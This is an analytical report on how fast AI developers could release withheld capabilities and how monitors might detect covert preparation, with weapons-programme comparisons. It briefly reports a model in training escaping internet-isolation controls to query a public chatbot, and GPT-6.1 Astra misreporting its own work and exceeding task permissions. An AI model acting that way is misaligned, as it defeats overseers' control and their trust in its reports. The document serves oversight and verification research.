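In the last month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to work on safeguards and doubled the number of people on the problem. A company is unlikely to do that for a job that is comfortably on schedule, so the safeguards were probably on or near the critical path. Because staff can be reassigned, the duration of this step depends on how many people a developer is willing to take off other work, and the 28 days in the example could be shorter at a company that treated the release as an emergency.

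Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls, with immediate effect, that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and trained the new classifier while they were down. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, so this work took at most 18 days if Anthropic started it after the order. That is less than the 28 days the example assumes for safeguards, but the job was much smaller. Anthropic was fixing one known weakness in a system that already worked, and it had just enlarged the team.

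Fable 5 was available again on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, one day after the government lifted the controls. This is the closest thing in the public record to a direct measurement of how long the final step takes. The model had been in service three weeks earlier, the new safeguards were finished, and only permission was missing. Anthropic presumably expected the decision, since the government had approved Mythos 5's return to some US organisations on 26 June. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services was to follow as quickly as possible, so the rollout was staggered. An assessor should probably treat the example's seven days for approval as time for deliberation, because the step can take a day when the people in charge have already decided.

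GPT-6 Astra seems to have moved to release faster than Mythos Preview. OpenAI determined on 7 August that the model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and began releasing it 27 days later. But OpenAI had already trained the model far enough to test it by 7 August, so the whole path to release took longer than 27 days. The last part may have needed less time, because the 27 days include delays that had little to do with preparing a product. On 18 August OpenAI reported that some training and evaluation of Astra was continuing under its new security rules, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

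The Astra case does show that the steps overlapped. In those four weeks, OpenAI was still doing some training on Astra-class models while it rebuilt its security and tested the models. Help Net Security reported on 10 August that OpenAI had also promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's cybersecurity capabilities before deployment. The system card of 3 September lists outside alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Each step would have had to be very short for a company to do all this in sequence within 27 days.

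OpenAI's pause concerned training rather than release, but it shows how one fault can delay several steps at once. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the controls that kept it off the internet and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run first. It then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system again to look for further gaps.

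For a model in final training or capability testing, such a pause adds its full length to the critical path. An 11-day pause would extend the example from 77 days to 88. Work on servers could continue, but finishing it sooner would not bring the release forward. OpenAI said it would not resume training the affected model. A pause can therefore end with a particular model never being released, even though the developer keeps the method and can apply it to another model.

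The 11-day pause may include the least unnecessary delay of these intervals, since OpenAI had set technical conditions for ending it and was losing training time until it met them. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of AI agents tried to escape from the research systems and found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services. OpenAI repaired them, tightened its network restrictions and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. The company judged for itself when it had done enough, which is faster than waiting for outsiders to agree. In a separate pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not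 verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Nearly two months passed between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, but this gap is harder to interpret. If the two models share a base, it is roughly how long OpenAI took to repair a model that had failed its safety standards and get it through another set of reviews. If they don't, OpenAI may have started preparing the newer model long before the cancellation, so the gap can't be used to time any particular step.

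GPT-2 is the oldest case and almost the reverse of the others, because OpenAI chose nearly all of the delay. OpenAI announced the text-generating model on 14 February 2019 and withheld the full version because it feared misuse, such as writing fake news. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. The full model was already finished in February. OpenAI planned to publish the weights for others to run on their own computers, so it didn't need classifiers or many servers, and it could probably have released the model in a day. It used the delay to look for signs of misuse and to let others study the smaller versions. A monitor that took this delay as the time OpenAI needed to release a language model would have overestimated it by almost nine months.

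An assessor could make the same mistake with any interval in the table. An assessor with access to a developer can avoid it by asking when each step started and finished and why there were any gaps between steps. If a developer spent 20 days on safeguards and then held the finished model for 40 days until a planned launch, the 40-day wait was commercial timing and the developer could skip it next time. An assessor without such access has to treat public dates as rough evidence about individual steps and keep the estimated range wide.

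### Release without safeguards to a few users

In the public release described so far, building safeguards and having outsiders test them take 42 of the 77 days. A developer that skipped both and released the model to only a few dozen users would need 14 days for training, 14 for its own tests and 7 for approval, or 35 in all. It would need little extra capacity, because those users could share the servers on which it already tests the model. If it had trained and tested the model before the decision, only approval would remain.

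Much of this work already happens during ordinary development. Anthropic gave its expert testers and trial participants a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview with search and research tools, so a small group was already using the unprotected model for demanding work. To give another small group the same access, a developer would need to create accounts, agree terms and perhaps provide some training, none of which is likely to take weeks.

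The approvers also have less to consider. A public release exposes a model to millions of strangers, so the developer has to show that the safeguards will hold against determined attackers. If the only users are 50 trusted employees or officials, the developer may decide that vetting them is enough protection. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was meant only to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems, so Anthropic didn't have to determine that day whether the public could misuse it.

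The government approved the return of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic could know who these users were, but it couldn't check the nationality of the general public. The gap was short and the government controlled both dates, so this is weak evidence about how fast a developer could move on its own. But it fits the general pattern that releasing to a short list of known users avoids problems that come with a public release.

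Some things would still slow a developer down. A government that wanted the model on its own machines would need suitable hardware, and engineers would have to move the weights and set up the software securely. A model that misreports its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, would be of limited use until the developer fixed it. The developer's own rules can also apply when only a small group uses the model. OpenAI has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, even inside the company, since it found that the model might be Critical. But these rules hold only as long as the developer chooses to keep them, and someone who has decided to release a model without safeguards has already set some of them aside.

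An assessor therefore needs at least two time estimates for each withheld capability, one for public release with safeguards and one for release to a few users without safeguards. In the example, a developer that has trained and tested its model but done nothing else still needs 28 + 14 + 7 = 49 days to offer the capability to the public. It could truthfully report this and still be able to give the capability to a government within a week.

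## Recognising preparation made in advance

A developer may be a week from release because it secretly prepared, or because its staff finished most of the steps during ordinary work. An assessor can't tell which from the time remaining, so the assessor has to look at how and why the developer did each step.

### Each step and the work it resembles

A developer can do at least part of every step before it decides to release anything. Nearly all of this early work looks like work that a developer with no such plan would do.

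| Step | How much can come early | Ordinary work it resembles | What would suggest preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | All of it, if the method is known | Research for the next model | Training for the needs of users the developer says it won't serve |
| Capability tests | Most, using snapshots | Safety research; checks before internal use | Regular retesting of a model the developer says it has shelved |
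| Safeguards | Most; refusal training needs the model itself | Protection of other models, or of research systems | Safeguards tailored to one withheld capability and one group of users |
| Outside testing | Most, once safeguards exist | Voluntary audits | Questions to the testers about a launch that the developer denies planning |
| Cost reduction | All | Savings on every model | Tuning for far more users than the developer has staff |
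| Serving capacity | All | Growth of existing products | Servers reserved for a product that does not exist |
| Approval | Some; approvers can settle conditions in advance | Contingency planning | A complete approval that lacks only a date |
| Rollout | Contracts, accounts and user training | Sales work | Terms and instructions for something not on offer |

Each item in the last column could still have an innocent explanation. For example, a company might retest a shelved model to check that its tests still work.

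### Why a single activity reveals little

Developers use unreleased models internally because they want the best tools for their own work. Transformer reported that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Staff who use a model this heavily find its faults, and engineers learn to run it reliably, so less work remains before a public release. An outsider who saw only the increase in computing could have mistaken it for a trial of a secret product.

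Safety research has the same effect. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved. OpenAI wants a model to keep working when it meets an obstacle, but also to stay within the task it has permission for. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models but didn't stay within its task well enough. OpenAI has reason to study this problem for the sake of later models. If its researchers do so by training GPT-6.1 Astra further, their safety research also removes the fault that stopped the release.

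Building safeguards early doesn't show an intention to release either, since OpenAI requires them during development for any Critical model, "irrespective of deployment plans". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security for research systems took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed frontier research. These burdens also give a developer a reason to make its models cheaper to run, even if only its own staff will ever use them.

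A large computing cluster is a physical installation that needs power and cooling, so serving capacity is easier to detect than to interpret. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws on arms control research by Vaynman and Volpe on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The article points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

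Some safety policies would make capacity even harder to interpret as a sign of preparation. IFP, a US think tank, proposes that if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, developers should have incentives to move staff and computing from it to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. A developer that complied fully would also build up the servers and safeguards it needs to release a withheld model.

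The assessor can express the difficulty as a ratio. An observation raises the probability of covert preparation only to the extent that it is more common among developers who are preparing than among those who aren't:

odds after = odds before × (frequency if preparing ÷ frequency if not)

Suppose an assessor starts with a 5% probability that a developer is covertly preparing, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then finds that the developer uses the model heavily inside the company. If 90% of developers who are preparing do this, and so do 60% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to about 7%. If the assessor instead finds servers reserved for a product that doesn't exist, and this happens in 40% of covert preparations and 2% of other cases, the ratio is 20 and the probability rises to about 51%. These frequencies are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate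 the real ones. Even so, the assessor should clearly spend more effort looking for rare mismatches than counting ordinary activities. Ordinary activities also tend to occur together at any busy developer, so finding several raises the probability less than multiplying their ratios would suggest.

### Combinations that would be informative

The reserved servers are informative because they conflict with the developer's account of its plans. To establish that conflict, the assessor needs the confidential plans as well as the public ones, since companies routinely reserve capacity for products they haven't announced. A product counts as nonexistent only if it appears in no plan that the developer has shown the monitor and growth in existing products couldn't account for the servers.

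A developer that keeps a shelved model ready for release has to keep spending money on it, because it must retest the model when the safeguards change and keep its software working on current servers. Storing a copy of the weights costs very little and is almost no evidence of preparation, but repeatedly retesting the model and updating its software is hard to explain if the developer has really given up on it.

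Work that a developer is not doing can also be a sign of preparation. If a developer says it is withholding a capability until the safeguards are ready, but is signing up users and has hardly anyone working on the safeguards, it may be preparing to release the capability without them.

Preparing to release withheld capabilities to a few users leaves less evidence than preparing for a wide release. Researchers already use helpful-only versions of models for testing, so the existence of one is weak evidence of covert preparation. The evidence would be stronger if people who do no testing had lasting access to it, particularly if they also had support staff and instructions for practical work. This could still be a legitimate pilot project, so the assessor would need to check whether the people who normally review such access had approved it.

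The best clue may be who knows about the work. A company can usually keep a model secret from competitors without hiding it from its own safety reviewers or leaving it off a confidential list for a regulator. The same technical work is much less worrying if the reviewers know about it and the regulator has an accurate description of it.

A developer could get close to release without producing any of these combinations, because ordinary work may have completed most of the steps. Finding none is therefore only weak evidence that the time to release is long.

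### Why a developer would prepare in secret

Fear of a rival is probably the most general motive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause that benefits two countries, though each is tempted to advance secretly unless monitoring makes that unprofitable. Even where cooperation is possible, it remains a stable outcome for both to race, because neither wants to stop alone. The model concerns states, but two companies that have promised restraint face a similar temptation.

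Commercial pressure is a more ordinary motive. A developer has already paid to train a withheld model and gets no revenue from customers until it releases the model. It therefore has reason to finish all other launch work while the safety reviewers are still deciding, so that it can launch as soon as they agree. This is acceptable if the reviewers and the regulator know about it. A developer may be tempted to hide the work if it has told the public that no release is near, or if it worries that visible launch plans will look like pressure on the reviewers.

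In a crisis, such as a war or a large cyberattack, a government might want a withheld capability within days. A developer that expects such a request could prepare a version for a few officials and keep it secret, perhaps at the government's insistence.

These motives lead to different preparations. A developer that wants to match a rival's product needs enough servers for public use and probably safeguards. One that expects a government request needs terms of use, a way to vet users and perhaps a copy of the model that runs on government machines. An assessor with some idea of the motive can look for the preparations it requires.

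### When an agreement is about to end

Developers may also prepare because a restriction has an end date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how an agreement that caps the computing used to train a model might end. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents. But developers who are confident that the parties won't renew the agreement can use the remaining time to prepare for faster development afterwards. The end date is also a poor measure of whether it has become safe to proceed, because it arrives whether or not anyone has dealt with the risks. Finke suggests that the parties might have to amend the restrictions to cover preparation, which would make them harder to enforce.

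The enforcement problem is much the same as the one in the table. A cap on training doesn't stop a company from buying chips for its existing services, collecting data or improving its methods in small experiments. All of these would help it train a larger model the day after the cap ends. To forbid them, the parties would have to restrict much ordinary business or judge the purpose of each purchase.

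Preparation can happen without anyone intending it. In Gan's model, total computing power doubles every six months, including during the pause, and one country starts six months behind the other. If that country secretly resumes full-speed work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it complies for two years first, it needs only 5.74 months, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Gan presents these numbers as illustrative, and the growth rate is an assumption. But some reduction in the catch-up time seems hard to avoid as long as the parties keep adding computers that they could use for research.

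Longer pauses make the effect much larger. In *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the speed of research, so speed would double every year. At that rate, research would restart after five years at 2⁵ = 32 times the speed at which it stopped. Growth may well slow before then, but the project's suggestions for further work mention a similar criticism by Tom Davidson, who calls the extra computing power "dry tinder" because developers could quickly redirect it to capability research if the restrictions broke down. One proposed answer is to limit the computing power itself, which would also be easier to enforce.

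*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that catching up quickly after a pause could increase the danger if risk grows more than in proportion to the speed of development. If risk grows only in proportion, the danger per month is higher but lasts for fewer months, so the total from this source stays the same. Nobody knows which assumption is right, so it would be unwise to let a large stock of idle computing power build up and count on a smooth restart.

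An expiry date at least gives everyone the same warning of the earliest lawful release. Preparation leaves that date unchanged but makes the release larger or the development after it faster, and makes it easier for a party to break the agreement early. It also gives the developers who have prepared a stake in ending the agreement. Finke observes that an expiry date could become a focus for lobbying over renewal, and a company with a new data centre waiting for that date would have a strong reason to lobby against renewal.

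A right to withdraw early is different because nobody knows the withdrawal date in advance. Finke recommends four months' notice, based partly on how quickly a state outside the agreement could build a large data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months. A member that gave notice and started work the same day could complete the 77-day chain in the earlier example before it was free to release the capability. If it respected the notice period, the other members would have four months' warning whether or not it had prepared in advance. If it had secretly prepared and then ignored the notice period, they might have only days.

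### What secrecy costs

A secret project has to trust everyone who works on it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how quickly secrets come out. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a year, deliberately or by accident, the probability that it has come out after t years is

1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated after a cure became available. These two each gave about four in a million. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods, which gave 245 in a million, about sixty times as high.

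The gap comes largely from how Grimes counted the people involved. For PRISM he used all 30,000 of the agency's staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme, and for Tuskegee all 6,700 officers of the Public Health Service. He chose high counts to favour the secret-keepers. For the FBI he used 500. The higher rate may therefore be the better guide to a small project in which everyone counted knows the secret.

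With both rates, the formula gives these probabilities of exposure:

| People who know | Time | At 4.09 in a million | At 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 days | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 1 year | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 70 days | 0.08% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 0.4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5 years | 2% | 66% |

The risk of leaks is a real deterrent to a large, lasting programme but a weak one to a short project by a few people. Grimes concluded that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable. That may be true of a secret that must last for years, but covert preparation can be small and brief. Even if each of fifty people had a 1% chance per year of exposing the project, the chance of exposure within 70 days would be only about 9%.

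The estimates could be wrong in either direction. All three secrets in the data came out, and leaving out secrets that never did makes leaks look more likely than they are. The model also assumes that people decide independently whether to speak, but one person's decision to speak may encourage others. Grimes later changed the formula for groups whose size varies (*Correction*, 2016), but the formula for groups of constant size still stands.

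People at AI companies may be much more willing to talk. Mills had more than two dozen sources for a report on unreleased models, and the Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Scher and colleagues think whistleblowers could be effective against secret treaty violations, partly because the people involved may fear the technology. This seems plausible, although a company could pick people who don't share that fear for covert work.

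An insider's objection also has to reach someone who will act on it. In the FBI case, Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters between 1992 and 1997 to his superiors, who ignored them. The public learned of the problem in 1998. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, which would help objections reach someone willing to act.

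A team that keeps its work secret from colleagues can't easily use their help, so it may have to repeat tests or rebuild tools that the company already has. Security measures slow the work further. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that after Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, the National Security Agency required two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data, watched staff for unusual behaviour and carried out independent audits. A company hiding a project from a regulator would presumably need similar measures.

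Secrecy also means less outside testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's agreement to let four assessors inside, with arrangements that include discussions with employees. A company with a secret project would have to keep it from such assessors. Without their findings, the model would be more likely to have undiscovered faults when the company released it, probably in a hurry.

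Legal and reputational losses depend on the preparation being discovered. Finke argues that if the parties to an agreement can't physically stop each other's AI development, the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation. That damage matters more if the state still gains from trade with the others. A company has customers, investors and regulators to consider, and the California suit over OpenAI's safety assurances suggests that it might also have to defend its statements in court. A developer that expects to keep its secret, or expects a successful release to make up for the scandal, will give these losses little weight. Duplicated work and weaker testing are drawbacks for the developer whether or not anyone finds out.

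### The case for being ready

Much of this preparation would be prudent if the developer did it openly. A rival's launch or a government's request can put a company under sudden pressure to release a model, and the release will be safer if the company has already built and tested the safeguards. Otherwise it must refuse, rush the safeguards or release the model without them. IFP similarly argues that governments will respond haphazardly to the risks of automated AI research unless they prepare.

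OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows some of the benefit. By 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, the company had spent more than three weeks strengthening its controls. If it had waited for certainty, it would have had to delay the release or do the work in the remaining two days.

Readiness to release a model can also deter rivals from breaking a pause. If a developer can release a comparable model within a week, a rival that breaks the pause gains at most a week's advantage, which may be too little to justify breaking it. In Gan's model, deterrence also depends on whether a country can respond in time once it discovers a secret advance. Readiness deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, so a developer that wants to deter has no reason to hide it.

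The main objection is that readiness makes release more tempting. When only approval remains, each further week of restraint has an obvious downside, and the approvers may find it hard to refuse. Two developers that are each a week from release may also grow nervous about each other, because neither would have long to check a rumour about the other. This is a serious objection to keeping every step complete, but a much weaker one to building safeguards early, since they make any release safer, including an unplanned one. Reserving servers and signing up users don't make release safer, so a developer that holds off on those steps keeps most of the safety benefit and gives others more time to check rumours about it.

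When a developer declares its readiness, the monitor can correct its estimate. If the developer in the earlier example had declared that only 7 days of work remained, the monitor would have known that 14 days was too long to take to notice a decision. It could then have looked for a faster way to learn of a decision, or asked the developer to promise a waiting period before any release.

However, the declaration wouldn't have slowed the release, and the monitor would still have learned of the release a week late unless it changed something itself. An accurate declaration about one model also doesn't show that the developer has no other models, or that the declaration will still be accurate next month. The monitor has to check both for itself.

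## How weapons programmes shortened their readiness in secret

For some secret weapons programmes, we now know roughly how long the state took to act after deciding to. Four examples are the Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961, Japanese ships built for conversion into aircraft carriers, Soviet factories kept ready to make biological weapons, and India's nuclear tests of 1998. In each case, the state did part of the work early while holding back the capability itself, and hid either the work or its purpose. In this comparison, releasing an AI capability corresponds to the first test, the ship's entry into the fleet or the start of production, not to an attack.

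### The Soviet Union resumes nuclear testing

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October while the nuclear powers negotiated a ban. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the date for talks but not to a moratorium. Both countries nevertheless stopped testing within days of each other, and neither tested again for 34 months. There was no treaty or inspection, so each relied on the other's restraint.

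On 28 August 1961 the Soviet Union warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia. Two days later it announced that it would resume testing, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. Ogle's history counts 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT). President Kennedy said in an address, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), that the Soviet Union had been preparing secretly for many months. It probably could not have carried out so large a series so quickly otherwise.

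Six days after the first explosion, American intelligence agencies completed an estimate, the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to resume testing, and that contingency work at the test sites had begun many months earlier. If so, the Soviet Union needed about five weeks from decision to first test.

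Kennedy believed the Soviet Union had deceived him throughout the negotiations. The agencies' account allows a milder reading. They thought that in the spring Soviet leaders expected the United States to test first and take the blame, leaving the Soviet Union free to follow. At the end of July Khrushchev told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that he was under strong pressure to test but had so far put off the decision. He may have been lying, but a state can spend months preparing for something it hasn't decided to do. The preparation shortens everyone else's warning whether or not the state was sincere about the talks.

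American officials had spent much of 1961 trying to determine whether the Soviet Union was already testing in secret. The agencies issued an estimate in April, and in early August a panel of scientists told Kennedy that secret tests were feasible but that there was no evidence either way. Preparing to test, however, broke no promise and produced no explosion that instruments could record. The announcement evidently surprised Kennedy, whose aide Theodore Sorensen later called his first reaction unprintable. The airspace warning came four days before the first test and about a month after the probable decision.

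Officials knew why the Soviet Union might want to test. Its ambassador had said in the spring that continued French testing might compel it to resume, and the scientists wrote in a draft of their report that the Soviet Union might be under considerable pressure to do so. From this, officials could tell that a resumption was plausible at some point, but not that it was weeks away.

### What the United States had kept and what it had dismantled

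The United States had dismantled much of its own test programme. It closed the task force that ran its Pacific tests on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet series began. It had kept more of the programme in Nevada, where other projects still employed the contractors and used the firing systems. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, had also built eight or ten underground sites there under various headings, all able to take a full-scale explosion.

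A shortage of finished weapons would not delay a return to testing. In May, Norris Bradbury, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reported that he had five devices on the shelf that he could have tested immediately with a suitable site. The Commission's staff also thought that sites, measuring equipment and cable would determine how soon testing could resume. An outsider who counted only the available devices would have badly underestimated the time the country needed.

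Some American preparation was covert too. In May a Commission official warned that disclosing it might make the United States appear to be negotiating in bad faith. In June managers had contractors charge work on holes and tunnels to Vela Uniform, a research programme on detecting underground explosions. Bradbury had already suggested deepening a few holes under "this convenient umbrella". The charges were plausible because the research also needed holes and tunnels.

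This secrecy slowed the preparations. After reporters toured the Nevada site on 8 July and published stories about two tunnel complexes, the Commission's staff were under orders to do nothing more that the press could pick up. At the end of August the Commission had still not authorised drilling vertical holes, because people might notice. It had not bought the measuring cable either, although recent orders had arrived one to four months late. A government that hides its preparations may have to postpone the slowest items, because those are often the most conspicuous.

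Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the laboratories planned the first for 15 September. They could move so fast partly because the Commission's staff had decided that meeting the date mattered more than what the test would measure. The laboratories accepted one such test but won support for delaying later ones until they could collect useful results. An AI developer that releases a model without safeguards similarly saves time by skipping work it would normally consider essential.

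Atmospheric tests took far longer. On 4 September the Commission's general manager estimated that larger weapons, which it would have to test outside the continental United States, needed at least three months of preparation. Kennedy announced on 2 November that he was ordering preparations, and the tests began in late April 1962, nearly six months later. He spent part of that time reviewing which tests were necessary, so preparation alone may have taken less time. Even so, the laboratories needed months to prepare where they had dismantled tunnels and disbanded staff, compared with days where they had kept them.

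Each side's preparations also gave the other a reason to distrust it. The Soviet government claimed in its 30 August announcement that the United States was about to begin underground explosions and was only waiting for a pretext. The claim was exaggerated but had some basis. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy had decided in early August to prepare for underground tests, but not yet to hold any. Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, then advised against an almost immediate American test, partly because it would seem to confirm the Soviet claim.

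### Liners that could become aircraft carriers

Between the world wars, naval treaties limited Japan's total aircraft carrier tonnage. The military history site Weapons and Warfare describes how the Japanese navy got round the limit with a "shadow" programme of merchant ships that it could later convert into carriers. The navy paid 60% of the cost of two fast liners, Izumo Maru and Kashiwara Maru, which a Japanese shipping company had ordered. Their designers included features a carrier would need more than a liner would, such as extra space for fuel and electric cabling.

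Anyone could see that Japan was building two liners, but the navy's purpose was less obvious. The size of the navy's share of the cost would have been a good clue, though a subsidy alone would have been ambiguous because governments had other reasons to support shipping. A monitor would have needed the plans as well as the accounts to tell what the money was for.

The two ships became the carriers Hiyo and Junyo, which Weapons and Warfare considers the only conversions that fulfilled the programme's promise. Other ships took longer to become useful or never did. The navy also converted three slower liners that were still under construction. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Japanese aircraft carrier Kaiyō*, the first joined the fleet on 15 September 1941, before Japan attacked the United States. The others followed on 31 May and 25 November 1942, roughly six and twelve months into the war.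 These dates show that having suitable hulls did not give Japan a larger carrier fleet within weeks. They don't show how long the yard work took, because a conversion could start late or wait for a free dock.

Submarine depot ships (vessels that supply submarines) were another source of hulls. A naval history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists calls the results of these quick conversions discouraging. The yard had to strengthen Taigei's weak structure, and American bombers caused further delay when they hit the ship during the Doolittle raid of April 1942. Preparing a ship for conversion saved time only if the early work was sound, and the navy could not be sure of that until the conversion began.

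Some of the preparation was wasted because the navy used the ships for other purposes first. The three liners of the Asama Maru class were the original group in the subsidised programme. All three sank while serving as naval transports, so none became a carrier, according to Weapons and Warfare. Another liner, Brazil Maru, sank as a troopship before her conversion could begin. An AI developer could similarly lose the use of servers it had reserved for a launch if it lent them to its researchers, although it could take them back.

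American knowledge of the finished carriers was poor even in wartime. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Japanese Aircraft Carriers* (1943), a recognition guide, has only provisional silhouettes for several of them, and it mentions conversions of other tenders, liners, cargo ships and oilers that the navy knew of only from reports. On another sheet, the Division of Naval Intelligence (1943) recorded that Japan had converted one former depot ship in 1940, but still put question marks beside her displacement and speed. On the same sheet, it correctly identified Hiyo as the former liner Izumo Maru, but too late for this to serve as a warning.

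### Soviet factories for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and in 1974 created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that ran part of a large secret weapons programme. Some of its plants could make ordinary microbiological products in peacetime and switch to weapons in a wartime emergency. The Soviet Union therefore held back mass production but kept the factories, staff and methods it would need to start.

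One such plant was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Western experts estimated that it could have made 300 tonnes of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, but full production never took place. The ten months exclude the time needed to start production. Because nobody gave the order, the time from decision to production remains unknown, and testing one production line would not have shown it for the whole system.

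From outside, the plant was hard to tell from a civilian one because it also developed vaccines and diagnostic tools, and made some of them experimentally. But *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* describes how a directorate of the defence ministry supervised the Biopreparat plants and coordinated them with the military's own centres. The two systems also shared some staff and technology. An inspector who saw only the equipment might have accepted the civilian explanation, but would have found it harder to believe after seeing the chain of command.

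Even candid interviews with Biopreparat's managers might not have revealed what the plants were for in a war, because the managers often lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions. Similarly, an AI company's engineers may know that they are making a model cheaper to run but not who will use it.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military institute in Sverdlovsk and killed people nearby, which gave Western governments reason for suspicion. The Soviet Union then curtailed the anthrax work there but continued the programme, moving key specialists and equipment to Stepnogorsk between 1984 and 1987. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed a Leningrad institute of Biopreparat, an organisation that had by then existed for fifteen years.

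In 1961 the Soviet Union could prepare to test without breaking any agreement, but here much of the preparation was illegal. That made little difference to detection, because the convention had no inspectors. Finke suggests that an AI agreement may have to cover preparation as well as the banned activity. Such a rule would give other states grounds to object to any preparation they found, but they would still need a way to detect it.

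### India's nuclear tests of 1998

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and then did not test again for 24 years. A CIA article from April 1966, included in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), mentions reports that India was already doing limited research to reduce the time it would need to develop a nuclear weapon after deciding to build one. India's stated policy at the time was not to build nuclear weapons.

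American intelligence missed India's 1974 test. In early 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau had predicted that India could prepare an underground test without being detected, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. Reporting on the subject fell off in the 20 months before the test. Policymakers felt no urgency about it, so the warning did not lead to closer monitoring.

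In late 1995 American satellites picked up signs of preparation at Pokhran, India's desert test site, although Burr (2013) quotes a description of the images as "clear as mud". American diplomats protested, and India called the test off. Atal Bihari Vajpayee became prime minister in May 1996, and ThePrint reports that his secretary recalled Vajpayee's predecessor telling him the satellites were the reason for the cancellation. Vajpayee wanted to test too, but his government fell after 13 days, which was not enough time to complete the preparations, so the site was evidently still some way from ready.

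Vajpayee returned to power in March 1998. On 9 April he asked his scientists how long a test would take, and A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, one of the programme's leaders, told him 30 days from the decision, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state*. India tested on 11 May, 32 days after that meeting, though the timing also depended on India's president, who was due to be abroad until 10 May and did not know about the plan. Kalam's answer is a rare example of an insider estimating the time to use before the event.

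American officials were watching India throughout those 32 days. On 13 April the CIA completed a paper suggesting that the new government was not about to change its nuclear weapons policy. The next day the American ambassador to the United Nations raised the subject in New Delhi. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) reports that Indian leaders replied that they were unlikely to act hastily and were reviewing their whole security policy. Some of them may have meant it. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review of the failure, told reporters at the CIA (1998) that evidence gathered later suggested not all of the Indian leadership knew about the tests.

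The governing party's manifesto had given a public clue by promising to "induct" nuclear weapons, meaning to bring them into India's forces. Jeremiah thought American analysts and policymakers discounted it because they expected Indian politicians to behave like Western ones and drop an awkward promise after the election. They also saw how much India stood to lose economically. Pakistan had warned of a test as well, but Jeremiah remarked that it had been doing so since about 1974. Because Pakistan had repeated the warning for so long, it was weak evidence that a test was coming, even though this time it was correct.

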